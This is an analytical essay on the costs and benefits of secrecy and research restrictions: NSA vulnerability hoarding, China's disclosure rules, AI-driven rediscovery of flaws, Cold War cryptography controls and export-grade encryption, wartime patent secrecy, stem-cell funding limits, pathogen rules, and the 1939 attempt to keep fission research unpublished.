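Schneier (2017), in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, blamed the NSA for keeping the flaw secret but said its late warning prevented a true disaster, because the Shadow Brokers would otherwise have published an exploit before a patch existed. The value of the intelligence gained from the flaw also matters, but the only public evidence of that value is the claims of anonymous former employees.

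### How the US government decides

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. When an agency submits a flaw it has found, representatives of several agencies weigh its use for spying, policing or military operations against the danger of leaving it unfixed. In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions they ask, including how widely the vulnerable system is used, how badly the government needs the intelligence and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. Officials call a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if they think no one else will find it.

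The answer to the last question can settle whether officials disclose a flaw. When the RAND study came out, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose if rediscovery is rare and flaws live long. But the studies measure how often people find a flaw, not how often secrets are stolen, as EternalBlue was. A sound estimate of NOBUS would have to include the agency's record of keeping secrets, and the NSA's was poor by 2016.

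NSA directors have said that the agency discloses about 90 percent of the flaws it finds, but that figure doesn't measure how long the agency used the flaws before disclosing them. EternalBlue could count as disclosed, since the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it. Every flaw also counts equally toward the percentage, although the few that the agency keeps may be the most dangerous.

In November 2017 the White House published the rules, which name the agencies involved and require them to reconsider each year the flaws they keep secret. The rules still allow exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with outside parties. In 2016 the FBI had paid a contractor to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

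Congress later required annual figures. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies (ODNI), states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of these had first come up for review in earlier years, so reconsideration leads to some disclosures. The office did not know how many of the 39 flaws the vendors had patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the government didn't reveal how many flaws it kept secret, so outsiders can't check the 90 percent claim.

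Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, has said that disclosing everything would be "unilateral disarmament". Schneier proposed a compromise letting agencies keep a flaw secret for six months, or a year in exceptional cases. If others disclose flaws at a rate of 0.145 a year, the chance that someone else discloses a given flaw falls from 52 percent over five years to 7 percent over six months. A time limit also leaves fewer old exploits for a thief to steal. How much the limit would hinder an agency depends on how easily it can find new exploits, which only the agency knows.

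### China's reporting rules

The American process covers flaws that the government's own agencies find or buy. Since September 2021, China has required any company that learns of a flaw in its product, whoever found it, to inform the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, except with official involvement, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

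The ban on early publication resembles coordinated disclosure. The Chinese system differs in its two-day deadline, which means the state learns about flaws that nobody can yet patch. If a vendor took the 90 days that Project Zero allows, the ministry would know about the flaw for 88 of them. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad.

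The authorities have enforced the rules. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not informed it promptly, which gave other Chinese companies a reason to comply.

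Public disclosure has continued nonetheless. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that Chinese technology companies published more flaws in their own products after April 2026 than before, and that researchers outside China can publish flaws in Chinese products without the vendor's cooperation. These findings don't show what would have been published without the 2021 rules.

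Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days and thought the reporting rules were a likely reason. The timing fits, but Chinese hackers had already used several zero-days against Microsoft's Exchange e-mail servers in early 2021, months before the rules took effect. Showing that hackers got exploits through the rules would require tracing particular flaws from a company's report to an attack, and no public study has done this for more than isolated cases, if at all.

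### What AI does to rediscovery

Both 2017 estimates date from when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. Now many people can give the same AI model the same code. In the mailing-list discussion where Jeremy Stanley questioned keeping AI-found flaws secret, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

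That is well above the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found, though it is one developer's impression of one project. More people may also be looking for flaws than before, which would raise the rate even if they all used different tools. It is also hard to tell who found a flaw first. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents, lists 23 previously unreported flaws but does not claim to have been first to find any of them, even the 12 that maintainers confirmed.

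A direct comparison of AI agents suggests that they tend to find the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave eight agents code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The best four each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If three such agents made independent errors, together they would miss 0.25³ of the flaws, or 1.6 percent. The top three together missed about 10 percent, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight agents, far more than would be expected from independent errors.

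Because of this overlap, anyone with a rival model can probably find a flaw that one leading model finds easily. A flaw that every current model misses may stay secret until a better model comes out. In the same test, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Because a new model can expose many old secrets within weeks, a constant yearly rate may no longer describe rediscovery well. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption, which suggests that even advanced research results may not stay exclusive for long.

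Duplicate reports come from people who want flaws fixed. When the second person to find a flaw is an attacker, the developers see an attack while they are still keeping the flaw secret. There is little sign of a surge in such attacks so far. Attackers are known to have exploited roughly 1 percent of AI-found flaws, about the same share as for other flaws, according to CyberScoop (2026). These figures, like the 2017 studies, leave out attackers who stay undetected.

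Faster rediscovery weakens the case for hoarding flaws, since Busby's figure of 6.9 years comes from a period without these tools. But a flaw that has to stay secret for only a few days is still worth keeping secret, even if someone else is likely to find it within months. Bagnall argued that coordinated fixes matter more now that AI can work backwards from a patch, because users are safer if every affected project releases its patch at the same time.

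## What did decades of government control over cryptography do to security?

Intelligence agencies have tried to keep whole methods of encryption secret, as well as individual flaws. In traditional encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key and keeps a linked key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and working out the private key from the public one would take far too long. A shopper can therefore safely send a card number to a website they have never used. The private key can also produce a digital signature, which shows who sent a message.

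Governments wanted to control cryptography because they spy on one another by intercepting messages. They feared that published research would help foreign governments encrypt their messages better, and that it might expose weaknesses in their own codes. Their controls therefore covered both code-breaking, which mainly helps attackers, and encryption, which defenders need.

### A method invented twice

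James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ kept this work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea along with a method like Williamson's. They did not know about the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT came up with Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials.

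The general idea had stayed secret for six years and Cocks's method for four. Academics working on a similar problem then arrived at both without needing a theft or leak. GCHQ released its papers only in December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

GCHQ made little use of its lead in public-key cryptography. Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency had decided, correctly at the time, that his method was too expensive to use. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British also failed to think of digital signatures or to see the method as a way to manage keys. The second point is doubtful, since Chalkdust reports that Ellis was trying to cut the cost of sharing keys. But civilians would probably have waited a long time for public-key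 cryptography if they had depended on GCHQ to release it.

### Letters, secrecy orders and reviews

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work, to warn that publishing encryption research might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

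Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the university's lawyer concluded that publication was legal but advised the students not to speak, because Stanford would find it easier to justify paying a professor's legal bills than a student's. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him, and the government took no action. He had earlier tried to avoid interfering with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid, and an agency can't easily give such a warning without revealing something about what it knows.

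The NSA also had a chance to intervene before RSA existed, when it reviewed a grant application from Rivest to the National Science Foundation (NSF), but it raised no objection. According to an internal NSA history, the application's wording was so general that the agency did not spot the threat. Even expert reviewers can miss a dangerous result when they see only the research plan. In 1980 the NSA did object to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself, but the NSF funded both.

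The government had stronger powers over inventors who applied for patents. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason and did not say how long the order would last. Three inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, an Army official had advised against that order, but the NSA wanted it.

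Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, about two months after he received it. The Seattle inventors took their story to the journal *Science*, which published it in September, and the government lifted their order in October.

Inman sought a law to control cryptography research, like the one that keeps nuclear weapons information secret, but had no political support for it, so he settled for a voluntary scheme. From 1981, the NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors were free to refuse. Davida sat on the group that designed the scheme and cast the only vote against it, partly because he feared it would become compulsory.

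By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Reviewing papers this way was practical because only a few dozen people worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published. It also disliked authors sending papers to journals at the same time as to the agency, since journal reviewers could then read a dangerous result before the agency had objected to it.

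Inman recalled that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect in 1996, so it may have formally continued after most authors had stopped taking part. The Council found that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that there was no lasting chilling effect on academic research. Davida's fear did not come true, but the scheme also doesn't seem to have kept much information from foreign governments.

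### The attack IBM kept secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages that cash machines sent to its computers. IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Banks and other businesses then used it widely. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, had hidden a weakness in it.

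In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design DES, finally explained how IBM chose the tables that scramble the data. By 1974, the IBM team knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. Those patterns can reveal the key, so IBM chose tables that would make useful patterns very rare.

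After discussing the matter with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret because it worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee recorded IBM's explanation that the NSA had asked the company not to discuss sensitive information from the testing of DES.

Academics began to find parts of the method in 1988. In July 1990, Biham and Shamir (*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*) broke a reduced version of DES, which scrambled each message in eight rounds instead of the full 16, in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their best attack on full DES required the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, or more than a million gigabytes. Coppersmith considered this infeasible. He was defending his own work, but the estimate came from outsiders who were trying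 to break it.

The attack stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, and when it was published, DES users did not have to replace anything. DES would have resisted the attack even if IBM had published it in 1977, because the protection was built into the algorithm. After that date, secrecy could protect only users of weaker ciphers, and it also kept them from learning that they needed better ones. Researchers used this kind of attack to break FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese company NTT. It isn't publicly known whether other intelligence agencies had found the method before it was published.

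The NSA also weakened DES by pushing for a shorter key. According to declassified documents that Corrigan-Gibbs describes, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and IBM agreed to 56. An earlier IBM design had used 128. The documents are hard to reconcile with the agency's 1992 statement to a Houston journalist that it "did not impose or attempt to impose any weakness on the DES" (*The NSA Papers*, Abernathy, 1992).

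Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 a machine costing $220,000 could find a DES key in a few days, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. If it took three days, it would have needed about two years for a 64-bit key and 17 minutes for a 48-bit one. DES was originally expected to last 15 years, until 1992, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the agency responsible for the standard. The key was long enough to keep out ordinary criminals for that period, though perhaps not a wealthy government. Inman later said the aim had been to protect companies from competitors but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break the code.

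### Weak keys for export

The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. By the mid-1990s, most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the list of controlled munitions. A DES key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. For RSA, which needs longer keys to be equally secure, the limit was 512 bits. These rules restricted products that protect people, whereas the later Wassenaar controls targeted tools for breaking into computers.

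In the early 1990s the browser company Netscape was developing SSL, the system that first protected connections to websites. A server in the United States had to offer strong encryption to Americans and weaker "export-grade" encryption to foreigners. Netscape therefore designed SSL so that the browser and server agreed at the start of each connection on the best encryption both supported.

The rules were easy to get round. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that people abroad could download the strong version of a browser after a flimsy check of their location, or write the software themselves. Some American companies hired foreign programmers because it was easier to import strong encryption than to export it. The NSA said in 1992 that it approved over 90 percent of the licence applications referred to it. But that figure leaves out products that companies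 never submitted, and the approvals include products that companies had weakened to get a licence.

The government lifted most of the limits around the end of the 1990s, but the weak mode stayed in the software. Many servers kept it so that old programs could still connect, as Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019). Few people worried, because modern browsers no longer requested it.

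Researchers then found three ways to exploit these leftovers: FREAK in March 2015, Logjam that May and DROWN in March 2016. Each could expose a connection even when the browser and the website both supported strong encryption. By then, breaking a 512-bit RSA key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. The table shows how many websites were vulnerable to each attack when the researchers announced it. HTTPS is encrypted web traffic, and browsers accept a trusted certificate as proof of a site's identity.

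| Attack | Top million sites | Servers with trusted certificates | All HTTPS servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% | not given |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The FREAK figures come from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), and most of the DROWN figures come from *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016). The sites that accepted FREAK's weak keys included those of the White House, the tax authorities and the NSA. Logjam also affected e-mail, and Adrian and colleagues found that 14.8 percent of the mail servers they scanned were vulnerable.

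These percentages measure exposure, and nobody has shown that criminals used the attacks widely. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe that anyone had used the attack before they announced it. FREAK also required a faulty browser, and DROWN relied on other flaws in an obsolete version of SSL. Website owners could have switched off the weak mode at any time after the rules changed, but it existed only because of the export limits.

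Repairs were uneven. Within a week after FREAK was announced, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent, largely because a few companies that deliver web pages for many customers changed their settings. Among the top million sites, the vulnerable share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent because thousands of separate owners had to act.

About 15 years after the government lifted its restriction on cryptography, a third of the web's trusted servers still accepted the weak keys. A restriction is much harder to reverse once engineers have built it into products that other people depend on. This weakens the usual argument for acting early, which is that a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary.

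### Which controls made people safer?

The export rules did the clearest harm. They weakened the protection of ordinary users, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it elsewhere. Their main benefit would have been intelligence from foreign messages that stayed easy to read, but the value of that intelligence remains secret. Inman recalled that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had expected, but he attributed this to a lack of demand. The rules may have contributed by making good products harder to sell abroad, but we can't tell how much from his account.

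If demand was as low as Inman remembered, the NSA had also overestimated the danger of letting academics publish. Hellman had warned in 1977 that poor commercial encryption would itself threaten national security. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, made a similar point about the growing vulnerability of civilian computer systems in a 1981 report. Inman eventually agreed. Asked in 2014 what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the new systems could protect companies' information as well as the government's. He mentioned the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design.

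The NSA's review of cryptography papers did little harm, probably because it was voluntary and the agency seldom objected. For the same reasons, it can't have delayed foreign governments much. The secrecy orders could have done more damage because violators faced prison, but public protest ended the two best-known orders within months.

Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret is the most defensible of these restrictions. Secrecy was most useful before 1977, when it let IBM build a defence into DES without attackers learning the method and using it against older ciphers. Once DES was in use, IBM could have begun to help other designers protect their ciphers, but the NSA would have lost its advantage over foreign codes. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026 are a harder problem because they affect algorithms already in use. Secrecy will protect people only if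 they replace those algorithms before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

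## Do restrictions stop research, slow it or move it elsewhere?

The US Patent Office used the power behind George Davida's secrecy order far more widely during the Second World War, when it ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The government lifted nearly all of these orders in 1945, so economists can compare inventions kept secret for years with those kept secret for months. Researchers have made similar comparisons for limits on stem-cell funding and rules on dangerous pathogens.

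Suppose that after a new rule, a restricted field publishes 10 percent fewer papers while a similar unrestricted field publishes 20 percent more. If both fields would otherwise have grown at the same pace, the restricted field would have published 120 papers for every 100 it published before. It published 90, so the rule reduced its output by a quarter. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Its estimate can be wrong if the fields were already growing at different rates, or if scientists move from the restricted field to the comparison field.

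These studies count papers and patents and record where people produced them, but they do not measure how much harm a restriction prevented. A lost paper may be one the rule was meant to prevent, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily, or a useful one, such as a description of a vaccine. It is also hard to say whether a rule has failed when research moves abroad, because the move defeats a rule meant to keep knowledge from existing but not one meant only to keep public money out of the work.

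### Wartime patents

A July 1940 law authorized the wartime orders, which delayed the patent and kept the invention secret. Inventors could not appeal. The orders covered about 4 percent of all applications, but about 45 percent in cryptography and 38 percent in radar. By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited each wartime one. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have skewed a simple comparison of secret and open patents, so Gross used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. A secrecy order delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years but barely delayed one filed in 1945. If secrecy holds back later inventors, the early secret patents should be cited less than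 the late ones, relative to open patents of the same type and year.

Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, but only among patent holders without a contract from the government's wartime research office. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was the cause. The gap came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original and then faded. These fields seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work because of secrecy, but inventors did return to the ideas. The Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, so the counts miss some early follow-on work. However, Gross found a similar pattern in how often later patent titles used new technical words.

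Gross found no detectable effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If that explains the result, the government avoided much of the harm of secrecy by letting the people who most needed the inventions see them. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer, which gave them a reason to continue their work regardless of what the Patent Office did.

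The orders seem to have pushed some companies out of the affected fields. For every additional ten percent of a company's wartime applications in a field that were made secret, the company was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950. Among companies with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the difference was 6.7 points. Some of the effect lasted until at least 1960. These companies may have stopped inventing or kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they stopped inventing, because the effect was strongest in small companies, and large ones would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

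Gross tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by searching the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference. The search covered only one company, and other firms may have sold different products that did the same job.

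Secrecy appears to have kept the ideas out of print. Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and tracked their use in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Compared with new words from open patents, their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher. But published words are a weak test of what a spy could learn, and the military was keeping much of the same technology classified anyway.

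### Money for stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated stem cells from human embryos. The cells were promising for medicine because they can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (self-renewing laboratory populations of cells). States and private donors could still fund work on new ones. The restriction was based on a moral objection rather than a fear of misuse, but it shows what can happen when a field's largest funder withdraws from part of it.

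In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the papers that cited 16 key papers on these cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for key papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered that field at about the same time, and no new policy affected it, so its American and foreign trends gave an estimate of how American stem-cell research would have fared without the limits. Furman and his co-authors rejected other stem-cell research as their main comparison because scientists could easily switch to it from embryonic cells.

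They estimate that American output was 35 to 40 percent lower than expected. The shortfall shrank from 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 to 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference between American and foreign output was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the early fall probably had causes other than the policy. Output was already 51 percent below expectation in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues point to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. Their method also exaggerates the loss when research moves abroad, because a project that moves from Boston to Singapore lowers the American count and raises the foreign one.

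The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from federally funded research, which a poorer university would have found hard to afford. Scientists with foreign partners also did better. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect after that, whereas papers by Americans alone fell further. State money came too late to start the recovery, since the first state to fund research projects, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

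Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, conclude that the limits had no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of them, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research. But only 42 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's, so a poor American start hardly affects the total. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that American research fell behind in the early 2000s and then caught up.

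The limits changed where people worked and with whom. American states provided $250 million for the research in 2007, and California alone came to account for 30 percent of American publications. Nearly 30 percent of papers by American scientists had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive countries. In the unrestricted fields, the ratio was 1.5.

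Bush wanted to keep federal money out of creating new cell lines, and that work did suffer. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists did about 6 percent less of it than their overall record in the field would suggest. Countries with permissive rules did more. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field, so the limits may have both displaced American work and attracted competitors.

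### Rules for dangerous pathogens

The American rules on pathogens were meant to prevent attacks. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, traces them to the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group. In 1995 he used a faked letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail. No law barred him from having the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving certain pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required everyone who held these pathogens to register, and added background checks and security requirements.

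A 2010 study by Dias, Casman and colleagues examined research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the new laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a comparison. The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002 because the government was also spending far more on the research, but each million dollars produced fewer papers. The table gives the averages that Morse reports, and the last column is calculated from them.

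| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. If costs would have risen by half anyway, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even that may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research or for the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. A sudden increase in funding would also temporarily lower the number of papers per dollar, because new projects take years to produce results. Morse helped to design the original rules and works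 for the agency that enforces many of them, but these objections are sound.

Scientists who worked under the rules found them a burden. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, some say that paperwork doubled the time their research took and that money for experiments went to guards and cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, had spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The sample was in Germany, and other countries had adopted similar laws that made them hesitant to share. Hensley's division worked on treatments for viruses, so the delay hindered defensive work.

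Research on the listed pathogens continued under the rules. At least two prominent scientists said publicly that they would give it up, but many newcomers started working with live pathogens from the list. Many of these newcomers did not stay, though some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. There was no similar influx into research on the unregulated bacterium. Work on the listed pathogens also spread to more institutions. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

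It is much less clear whether the rules prevented attacks. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010 and lost only one sample in 3,412 transfers, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. The rules would now stop an outsider like Harris from buying plague bacteria by post, but investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, where staff had legitimate access. The government later added checks on staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

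Pathogens are also hard to remove from the list. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on making these pathogens safer to study, notes that the government has published no criteria for removing one. The group under the strictest rules has changed only twice since it was created, both times by addition. A rule that made sense when there was no vaccine can therefore keep slowing research after one exists.

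### Why some research moves and some stops

A legal ban, unlike a funding limit, binds even researchers who have other money. Stem-cell research allows a rough comparison of the two. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, whose laws or prevailing attitudes restricted research on human embryos. Scientists there contributed to only 11 percent of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 25 percent of those on RNA interference and 28 percent of those on other stem cells. American scientists, who faced only a funding limit, had no such gap.

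The classification is uncertain, since Furman and colleagues count Japan as permissive. Without Japan, the restrictive countries' share still falls by more than half, to about 7 percent, compared with 15 and 19 percent in the other fields. Scientists in those countries may also have been less interested in the work, regardless of the law. Still, the difference suggests that a funding pause, such as the 2014 American pause on risky virus experiments, will hold back a wealthy laboratory less than a ban would.

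Even a strict national ban may do little to reduce world output if many able groups work elsewhere. If a country produces a third of the world's papers in a field and its output falls by 40 percent, world output falls by about 13 percent, assuming nobody abroad takes up the work. In embryonic stem-cell research, groups abroad did take it up. A secrecy order, by contrast, lets the inventor continue but prevents everyone else from building on the result. It doesn't stop a foreign team from making the same discovery, as happened when Americans reinvented GCHQ's public-key cryptography.

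Restrictions are harder to avoid when the work depends on something rare. Smallpox no longer circulates in nature, so controlling the laboratory stocks controls most access to it. Anthrax does occur in nature, and Morse accepts that someone with microbiological training could isolate many of the listed pathogens. Money can also be scarce, but it is far easier to replace than a stock of smallpox, as when Harvard's donors replaced a federal grant.

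Governments use export controls to exploit this dependence, sometimes with the aim of reducing innovation abroad. In 2007 the US government restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. It had first listed 77 types of product but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses those 18 as a comparison group, and its preliminary results suggest that the controls deterred innovation in China. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the 18 partly by how much of the trade came from the United States, which also affects how easily Chinese companies could buy the products elsewhere. The US government also uses the Entity List, which restricts sales to named organisations, but findings are mixed on whether Chinese companies patented less or more after being listed.

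Restrictions and the political tensions around them can also lead researchers to go elsewhere. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that as tensions between the United States and China rose, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. The study covers the tensions as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any one rule contributed. Some of those students would have worked on technologies that the American government wanted to keep from China. If they trained elsewhere, American laboratories lost their work, and American rules on research didn't apply to them.

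## What did early restraint achieve in nuclear physics and biology?

The physicists studying nuclear fission in 1939 worked in several countries, so no single government could have restricted their research. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to persuade them to restrict it themselves. In fission, a neutron hits a uranium nucleus and splits it. If each split releases enough new neutrons to cause another, the result is a chain reaction, which could power an electricity plant or a bomb.

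Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard complained that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". This is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

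### One group's refusal

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. When Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which Fermi's and Szilard's teams had also just discovered.

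That month German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival American group supported the plan. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that important results could stay secret.

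Joliot refused to withhold publication, and on April 7 his group sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia physicists then gave up on the plan and published as well. One group's decision was enough to defeat the plan, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

Joliot's group had sensible reasons. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted by two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had then considered, one made from tons of natural uranium. And a news release had wrongly suggested that an American team had already published their main result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,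 the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead gives as the reason a letter that an American journal printed before everyone had joined the agreement.

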